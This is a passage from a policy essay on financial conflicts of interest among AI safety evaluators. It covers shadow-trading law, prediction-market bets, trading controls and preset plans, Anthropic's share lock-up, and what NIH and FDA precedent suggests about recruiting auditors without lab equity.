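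Lawyers call this shadow trading. In an ordinary insider trading case, the insider trades in their own company or one doing a deal with it, as Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* explains. But Incyte had no part in the Medivation deal. The SEC brought the case in 2021, its first of this kind, and a jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. That September the judge refused a new trial and imposed a $321,000 penalty, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024) reports that this was three times what Panuwat had made, the maximum the SEC had asked for.

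The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* describes the two points the trial court relied on. First, Medivation and Incyte belonged to the same small niche, so news about one was important to investors in the other. Second, Panuwat's trading violated Medivation's insider-trading policy and his confidentiality agreement, and therefore breached his duty to Medivation.

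Panuwat appealed, and on 11 June 2026 his lawyers told the Ninth Circuit that Medivation's policy had allowed the trades and that upholding the verdict would encourage companies to write vague policies. The judges were sceptical of both sides, according to Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory.

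An AI evaluator's duty would be easier to prove than the importance of the information, provided that the contract forbids all trading on the information, not just trading in the lab's own shares. Unlike Incyte, most AI rivals are parts of much larger companies. A three-month delay to Claude might win customers for xAI, but xAI's owner, SpaceX, may hardly gain in value because it also has a rocket business.

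*‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic, also owns about 14% of it. A 5% fall in Anthropic's price from $83 would cost Alphabet about $7.8 billion on paper. An evaluator who bought Alphabet shares on bad news about Anthropic might well lose money, but the trade could still be illegal.

Suppliers vary in the same way. The chipmaker in the earlier example would lose only 0.5% of its revenue, which may be too little for investors to notice. But if a data-centre company got 40% of its revenue from Anthropic, and Anthropic also cut its orders there by a tenth, the company would lose 4% of its revenue. Selling its shares before the report came out would therefore be much riskier legally. A finding alarming enough to make governments restrict all large models would also matter to the chipmaker's investors.

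An industry-wide ban would spare evaluators these calculations, which they have an obvious reason to get wrong.

### Private shares

Insider-trading law also covers companies that aren't listed. In early 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least a year's service sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares to outside investors, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. A seller who knew of a serious unpublished flaw would have had an unfair advantage over those investors, who had less public information than buyers of listed shares do.

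A lab's control over private sales of its shares offers some protection, because the lab can postpone a sale until buyers know about a finding. Forge's *Anthropic IPO*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, notes that Anthropic warned against transfers it hadn't approved.

A lab's power to block share sales is also a problem when the shareholder has become an evaluator. Someone with $700,000 of OpenAI equity from an old job may need OpenAI's permission to sell it. If they are testing an OpenAI model at the time, OpenAI can reward or punish them by allowing or refusing the sale, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

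### Bets on prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. They can be far more tempting than shares. Suppose the market price implies an 80% chance that Anthropic will release its new model by March. A contract that pays out if Anthropic misses that date costs 20 cents. An evaluator who knows the release will be late could buy 50,000 contracts for $10,000 and make a profit of $40,000. Short selling $10,000 of Anthropic stock before a 5% fall would make $500.

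Thin markets limit how much anyone can bet at a given price. But evaluators can bet on an event that their own report helps decide, which gives them a motive to write a report that makes them win.

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired's report, adds that company policy forbids using such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the bets.

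American authorities arrested a Google information security engineer in May 2026 and accused him of making more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for on Google (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). By July he no longer worked at Google. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). The case may help settle how far American law reaches bets placed on foreign markets, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*.

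The closest parallel to a safety auditor comes from accounting. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case at a Big Four firm, whose staff already work under strict limits on owning clients' shares. A policy for AI auditors that mentions only shares would likewise fail to cover bets on prediction markets.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders on the grounds that their bets give everyone else a useful signal. A sudden fall in the odds of a launch might warn the public that something was wrong with a model, but it wouldn't tell them what. The evaluator would also profit most by keeping the finding quiet until they had finished betting. Publishing the report sooner gives the public more information without giving the evaluator a reason to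 delay.

### Four controls and what they miss

Companies don't rely on the law alone, because proving what someone knew is slow and expensive. The table lists the usual controls.

| Control | How it works | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted list | Staff may not trade in named companies | Trades by anyone who might have heard of a finding | Companies and bets that aren't on the list |
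| Pre-clearance | A compliance officer must approve each trade | Trades that clash with a project the officer knows about | Trades that staff don't report |
| Trading window | Staff may trade only in certain weeks, usually after quarterly results | Trades just before results | Findings that arrive while the window is open |
| Preset plan | Staff fix their sales in advance | Choosing when to sell after learning of a finding | The owner's interest in a high price on the sale date |

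A restricted list that changes with each project can reveal secrets. Investment banks therefore keep a second, secret list, often called a watch list. Compliance staff use it to look for suspicious trades, and they move a company to the restricted list once its deal is public. An evaluation group with a permanent restricted list doesn't need a watch list.

Pre-clearance works only if the officer who approves trades knows about every confidential test, and an unusual refusal can tip off the person asking, as it can at the SEC. Requiring long advance notice of trades, as the Federal Reserve does, makes a well-timed sale harder even if the officer doesn't know about the tests.

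Trading windows work better for financial results than for safety findings. A company knows when its quarterly results will be ready and can close the window beforehand, but testers might discover a dangerous ability ten days after the window opens. The company then has to stop everyone who knows about it from trading, and if it suddenly bans 30 safety researchers from trading, their colleagues can tell that something has gone wrong.

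### Preset plans and the waiting period

A preset trading plan sets the amounts, prices and dates of sales, or a formula for them, or leaves those decisions to a broker who doesn't have the inside information. The plan protects the seller only if they adopt it in good faith before they have any inside information and don't change the sales in response to what they learn later.

Executives found ways to exploit these plans. Alan Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that insiders' sales under the plans tended to follow rises in the share price and precede falls. In December 2022 the SEC responded by requiring a wait between adopting a plan and making the first trade. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days, and up to 120 if the company hasn't yet reported results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan. Everyone else except the company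 itself must wait 30 days, a group that would include most safety researchers and outside evaluators.

A 30-day waiting period may be too short for safety findings. If a lab keeps a flaw secret for ten weeks, a researcher who adopts a trading plan the day after discovering it could be selling for almost six weeks before the news comes out. Those sales would be illegal because the researcher knew about the flaw when adopting the plan, but someone would have to prove that. A lab could hold its safety staff to the 90 to 120 days that apply to executives.

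Even a plan to sell shares on set dates, made in good faith, can give a researcher a financial reason to delay bad findings, because the researcher may still control when they are published. Suppose a researcher's plan sells 2,500 shares on the 15th of each month, and a finding that would lower the share price from $83 by 5% is ready on the 12th. Publishing it on the 16th instead would save the researcher $10,375 on that month's sale.

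Smaller and more frequent sales reduce this incentive. If the plan sold 100 shares every trading day, each day of delay would save the researcher only $415. A minimum price strengthens the incentive. If the plan sold only at $85 or above, a fall from $88 to $83.60 would stop the sales, so the researcher would have a strong reason to keep the price up. In either case, the researcher would also lose 5% on every unsold share, as any other shareholder would.

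### Anthropic's plans for its staff

In July 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic was considering preset trading plans for all its employees. Companies normally reserve these plans for top executives and some finance and legal staff, and let everyone else trade in windows after results are published. Only 13% of the large American companies in the S&P 100 require or encourage even directors and executives to trade solely through such plans, according to a law firm's figures cited by Dong (2026).

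According to Dong's account, also based on The Information, Anthropic reportedly wanted information to keep flowing freely among staff after the listing. Dario Amodei gives them a long talk twice a month and often speaks frankly in the company's internal chat. If thousands of employees may have heard about an unpublished finding, an ordinary policy would force Anthropic either to stop all of them from trading or to tell fewer people. Preset trading plans would let it avoid both. This matters for safety because executives find it harder to ignore a dangerous result when more colleagues know about it. The drawback, as a lawyer quoted by Dong pointed out, is that employees couldn't choose when to sell.

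As of July, Anthropic was not known to have decided whether to require insiders to sell shares through preset plans, and it's unclear whether it later did. MarketWatch's account of the final prospectus describes when insiders may sell but doesn't mention such a requirement.

The lock-up is much looser at the start than the traditional six months. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina reported. MarketWatch put the total at up to 315 million shares, held by current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. The later releases, which MarketWatch doesn't divide between staff and other holders, are as follows:

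- up to 303 million shares on 15 December and another 303 million on 5 January;
- up to 353 million on 19 January and another 353 million on 2 February;
- 1.7 billion on the second full trading day after the company reports its 2026 results;
- the rest in stages over the following year, after each set of results.

The founders sold earlier, in the offering. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares at the fixed price of $83.

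Selling at the time of the listing is less worrying because a prospectus has to disclose the facts that matter to investors. Insiders should therefore have had less of an advantage that week than at almost any other time. If Anthropic had left out an important safety finding, the omission could have been illegal.

The staggered share releases are probably better for safety reporting than one large release, because nobody gains much by holding back a report until after any single date. Daily sales are better than monthly ones for the same reason. However, a normal trading window would be closed on 5 and 19 January, after the year has ended but before investors have seen the results. Staff whose shares are released on those dates would usually need a preset plan to sell them straight away.

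### Rules for evaluators and government testers

Apollo Research has published four conflict-of-interest rules, none of them about trading, though its longer internal policy may cover it. METR's six levels of confidentiality limit how many people learn of a finding, and so how many could trade on it.

The rules are clearer for testers who work for the US government. Federal ethics regulations forbid them to use non-public information for private gain, and the STOCK Act confirmed that insider-trading law applies to them. A 2010 law also bars them from using such information to trade futures and similar contracts, which probably include many prediction-market bets.

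An evaluation group that bans its staff from owning AI shares needs little pre-clearance, because the only trades left to approve are sales of shares that people owned before they joined. It still needs a record of who learned of each finding and when. Listed companies in Europe already have to keep such insider lists, and METR's confidentiality levels would be a good basis for one. If a suspicious bet appeared on Polymarket the week before a report, the group could at least tell investigators who had known about the findings.

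People who leave are easy to overlook. An evaluator who resigns is no longer bound by the group's trading ban but still knows about unpublished flaws. The law still applies to them, but nobody checks their brokerage statements. The group could use the employment contract to extend its ban until every finding the person knew about has been public for two trading days. To avoid revealing when findings will be published, it could instead apply the same fixed period, such as six months, to everyone who leaves.

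## Whether strict rules would leave enough qualified people

A strict ban on shares would make many former lab staff choose between their equity and the chance to audit their old employer. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all former staff would leave too few competent auditors.

The opposing view is that a scarcity of experts has become an excuse for avoidable conflicts. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration's expert committees have long argued that the agency could find qualified people without ties to drug companies. In AI, a similar argument would be that most holders of listed shares can sell them, so a ban would mainly exclude people who choose to keep their shares.

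### How many people the audits need

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI evaluators, or of how many used to work at labs. The known groups are small. METR lists about 25 technical staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said it has more than 100. Anthropic alone had roughly 5,300 employees when it listed its shares, though many of them don't work on models.

The number of auditors who must hold no shares depends on whom the ban covers. The White House Accord's six signatories need six lead auditors, or 12 people if each has a deputy who must meet the same standard. If each audit took a team of 15 and the ban covered the whole team, as it does in financial auditing, the total would be 90. A shortage of qualified auditors is therefore a weak objection to banning lead auditors from holding shares, but a more serious one to banning whole teams from doing so.

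Even a ban that covers whole teams excludes only people who can't or won't sell their equity. Many former OpenAI staff can't easily sell yet, but fewer former Anthropic staff will have that problem by the end of 2027.

### Former lab staff as subcontractors

If a long cooling-off period between working for a lab and auditing it would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent lab employees work as subcontractors with "a very specific technical remit" while someone else leads the audit. They say the auditors should justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

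Suppose an engineer has left Anthropic but still owns 10,000 shares. The auditors suspect that the company's logs omit some of what its AI agents do. The engineer knows where the records are and might find the gaps in two days, while an outsider might need a month. The engineer would be a good subcontractor for this task because somebody else can check the resulting list of missing records. Asking the engineer whether the monitoring is good enough would be a mistake, especially if the engineer helped build it.

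The lead auditor might still lead in name only while the subcontractor runs the audit. That could happen under any conflict rule, but this one gives firms a new reason to do it, because an expert who owns shares and would otherwise have led the audit now needs someone else's name on the report.

A regulator could test who led the audit by asking the lead to defend the conclusion from the records, without relying on the subcontractor's opinion. It could also compare their hours. If the subcontractor worked 400 hours and the lead 20, the lead probably didn't direct the audit. When no one without shares can check the subcontractor's work, the arrangement is little better than letting a shareholder lead, and the report should disclose that.

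### Cooling-off periods in financial auditing

American rules limit accountants' moves between audit firms and their clients in both directions. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year if one of the company's top finance executives had recently worked on its audit while at the firm. The firm loses the client, so it has a reason to watch where its staff go. European law makes the partner in charge of a listed company's audit wait two years before taking a senior job there.

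The SEC sets no fixed waiting period for people who move from a company to its auditor, but they may not audit any period in which they worked at the company. Someone who left in June 2026 couldn't work on the company's 2026 accounts but could work on the 2027 ones. A similar rule for AI might bar former lab staff from judging any model or safety system that the lab developed while they were there. This would stop them from judging their own work, but they could still own shares in the lab.

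A cooling-off period that covers only the former employer removes fairly little expertise. An evaluator who stays in the job for four years and could test six labs has 24 possible lab-years of work, and a one-year ban on testing one lab rules out about 4% of them. The loss is probably larger than that, because inside knowledge is most useful when it is recent.

A ban on joining a lab after auditing it could discourage more people. A young evaluator who had tested all six companies would have to wait before joining any of them. Limiting the ban to senior jobs, as the accounting rules do, would keep auditing attractive, but an evaluator who hopes for an ordinary research job also has a reason to please the lab.

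### What happened at the National Institutes of Health

In 2005 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scaled back its plan to make employees sell shares after scientists protested that good people would leave. The original plan covered about 6,000 senior employees and set a $15,000 limit for everyone else, according to the medical news site MDedge.

Even NIH's top 200 officials could keep some shares under the final rules. According to California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*, they could hold up to $15,000 in any one drug or biotechnology company and up to $50,000 in health care funds. The rules kept the ban on paid consulting for drug companies.

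NIH then surveyed its staff, and about 8,000 replied. According to NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results*, 56% expected the rules to hurt recruitment and 55% expected them to hurt retention. But 67% saw no effect on their own career prospects, and 19% saw a positive one. Nearly three-quarters thought the rules would improve the agency's credibility with the public.

Scientists were much more negative about the rules than other staff. The Associated Press reported that nearly 40% of those doing hands-on research were looking for other jobs, or considering it, because of the rules. Yet NIH found no change in scientists' rate of resignation or retirement in its 2005 personnel data.

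Those data ended only four months after the final rules came out, and they couldn't include people who had decided not to apply. A later survey of NIH faculty found that 80% thought the rules too restrictive. The share who consulted had fallen from 33% to 8%, but faculty were publishing as many papers as before, about 5.3 a year each.

In *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing*, Pallarito quotes Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who worked at NIH, as saying that reforms such as the absolute ban on consulting went "way beyond" preventing conflicts of interest. An AI evaluation group might therefore keep more people if it banned staff from owning shares in AI labs but allowed outside work unrelated to the labs.

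NIH's experience suggests that complaints are a poor guide to how many people will leave, but NIH never fully carried out the stricter plan. Its scientists also had secure jobs they already liked, whereas most AI auditors still have to be persuaded to take the job.

### Drug advisory committees

The FDA's advisory committees are a closer comparison because the agency has to recruit outside experts. Starting in October 2007, Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, and it removed the cap in 2012, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

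The table shows how many committee seats were empty, with most counts taken at the end of September. The percentages for 2007 and 2008 assume 620 seats, the total in 2013.

| Year | Cap on waivers | Empty seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Began the next day | 168, or about 27% |
| 2008 | Yes | 210, or about 34% |
| 2012 | In its last months | Up to 24% during the year |
| 2013 | No | 14% |
| 2014 | No | 15% |
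| 2023 | No | 21% |
| 2024 | No | 28% |

Vacancies rose in the cap's first year and were much lower after it ended, which supporters of waivers could cite. Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* called the 2013 rate an all-time low. But more than a quarter of the seats were already empty before the cap began, and vacancies had fallen well below their 2008 level before the cap ended.

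The FDA also filled seats after 2012 without granting more waivers. It granted waivers to 47 of 781 meeting participants in 2008, according to its *Annual Report on the Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2009), but to 3 of 1,115 in 2014. By 2024 the vacancy rate was back to 28%, even though there was no cap. The cap may have made recruitment harder, but other causes mattered too.

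Slow appointments may be one reason seats on FDA advisory committees stay empty. The FDA report *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* counts 369 nominees who were qualified and willing to serve, in a year when the agency filled only 116 seats. But the committee on obstetric, reproductive and urologic drugs had seven of its 12 seats empty and received only one nomination. AI auditing could likewise have enough evaluators overall but hardly any who understand both biological weapons and frontier models.

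Conflicts also explain few of the absences from meetings. In 2024 the FDA contacted people 762 times about serving at a meeting. Potential conflicts ruled them out 49 times, and other reasons kept them away 264 times. These figures don't include people who never applied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leveraging AdComm Membership* reports that the burdensome conflict-of-interest process discouraged some members from returning. Simpler forms might therefore help even if the rules stayed strict.

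Excluding people with conflicts could also lower the quality of advice. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) scored 124 committee members on their experience and publications. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the rest. With all else equal, a member would need about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications to raise their score by that much.

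The researchers then looked for people who could replace 17 members with waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, most of whom scored above the 0.40 average. Thirty had declared in published papers that they had no conflicts. But the same kind of search found direct financial conflicts for only 11 of the 17 members, though all 17 had needed waivers. If it missed conflicts among the candidates at the same rate, about 50 of the 70 had a conflict, which leaves about 20 candidates without one for 17 seats.

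That would be barely enough, and nobody asked the 20 whether they wanted to serve or checked that they covered every speciality. Ackerley and colleagues called the prospect of conflict-free committees "speculative". They did their study for the FDA, which was worried about losing its best experts, but their figures partly support both sides.

The FDA's waivers also show how an AI audit firm might justify an exception. The agency must publish the size of an advisory committee member's financial interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025 it let a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies take part because it needed the person's expertise. GAO criticised the FDA for not publishing general guidance on how it decides such cases, more than 13 years after a law required it. Without general criteria, readers can't tell whether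 an exception was made because qualified people were scarce or as a favour.

### A researcher who considers an auditing job

Suppose a lab researcher earns a $350,000 salary and also receives shares that vest at the end of each year, worth $1 million a year at today's price. An audit firm offers $300,000 but would require the researcher to sell the lab shares they already own. Those shares are worth $2 million and counted as $1.2 million of income when they vested.

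The researcher loses the next three years of vesting by leaving the lab, whether or not the audit firm bans shares. The ban adds only the cost of selling the $2 million in shares, which is mostly tax if the shares are likely to grow no faster than a broad fund. The researcher pays $160,000 in tax now instead of in three years, which leaves them about $24,000 worse off by then if investments grow 6% a year.

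A researcher who expects the lab's shares to rise 20% a year would see the sale very differently. The table compares the costs over three years, with the first two rows shown before income tax.

| Cost to the researcher | Shares expected to grow 6% a year | Shares expected to grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equity that won't vest | $3.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Lower salary | $150,000 | $150,000 |
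| Selling the vested shares | $24,000 | $880,000 |

The ban accounts for less than 1% of the total cost in the first case and about 16% in the second. Anyone willing to give up more than $3 million to become an auditor is unlikely to refuse over another $24,000. Some optimists might refuse over $880,000, but their shares are a particular concern because they believe most strongly that the lab will succeed.

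The ban matters more to someone who left the lab last year than to a current employee. The former employee has already lost any unvested equity, so selling the vested shares may be the main financial cost of becoming an auditor. A firm that wants to hire former lab staff should worry more about people who have left but still hold shares, especially private ones, than about persuading current employees to sell.

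Government jobs pay less. The main American federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000, and Britain's institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. With a $200,000 salary, the researcher's salary loss over three years would rise to $450,000, which is still much less than the lost equity.

### Ways to recruit more auditors

Higher pay would address the largest cost, but matching lab pay is expensive. The researcher would need another $1.05 million a year. At that rate, six lead auditors would need $6.3 million and 90 people would need $94.5 million, more than six times the budget of the American government's testing centre. A very high salary also gives auditors more to lose if an unhappy client leaves. Firms could instead raise salaries by less and hope that people who care about safety accept the remaining gap.

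Giving new auditors more time to sell their shares would burden the firm much less, since they could test other labs in the meantime. If the shares are private, the lab could agree in advance to let departing evaluators sell them at the next opportunity. Extra time won't help with people who want to keep their shares.

Tax relief on the sale would save the researcher about $24,000. Even an early employee whose $2 million of shares had cost almost nothing would gain only about $61,000 over three years. The relief might help someone who had already decided to change jobs, but it wouldn't persuade many people to leave the labs.

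Training could add people who have never owned lab equity to the pool of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training programmes if auditors are too scarce, and partnerships between large professional firms and AI specialists. Security testers are promising recruits because they already know how to break into networks and would mainly need to learn how AI models behave.

If labs hired away a fifth of 90 auditors each year, the field would need 18 new ones to stay the same size. Paying each recruit $300,000 during a year of training would cost $5.4 million a year, far less than matching lab pay for all 90. But the recruits would finish training too late for the first audits under the Accord, and they would still lack a former lab employee's inside knowledge.
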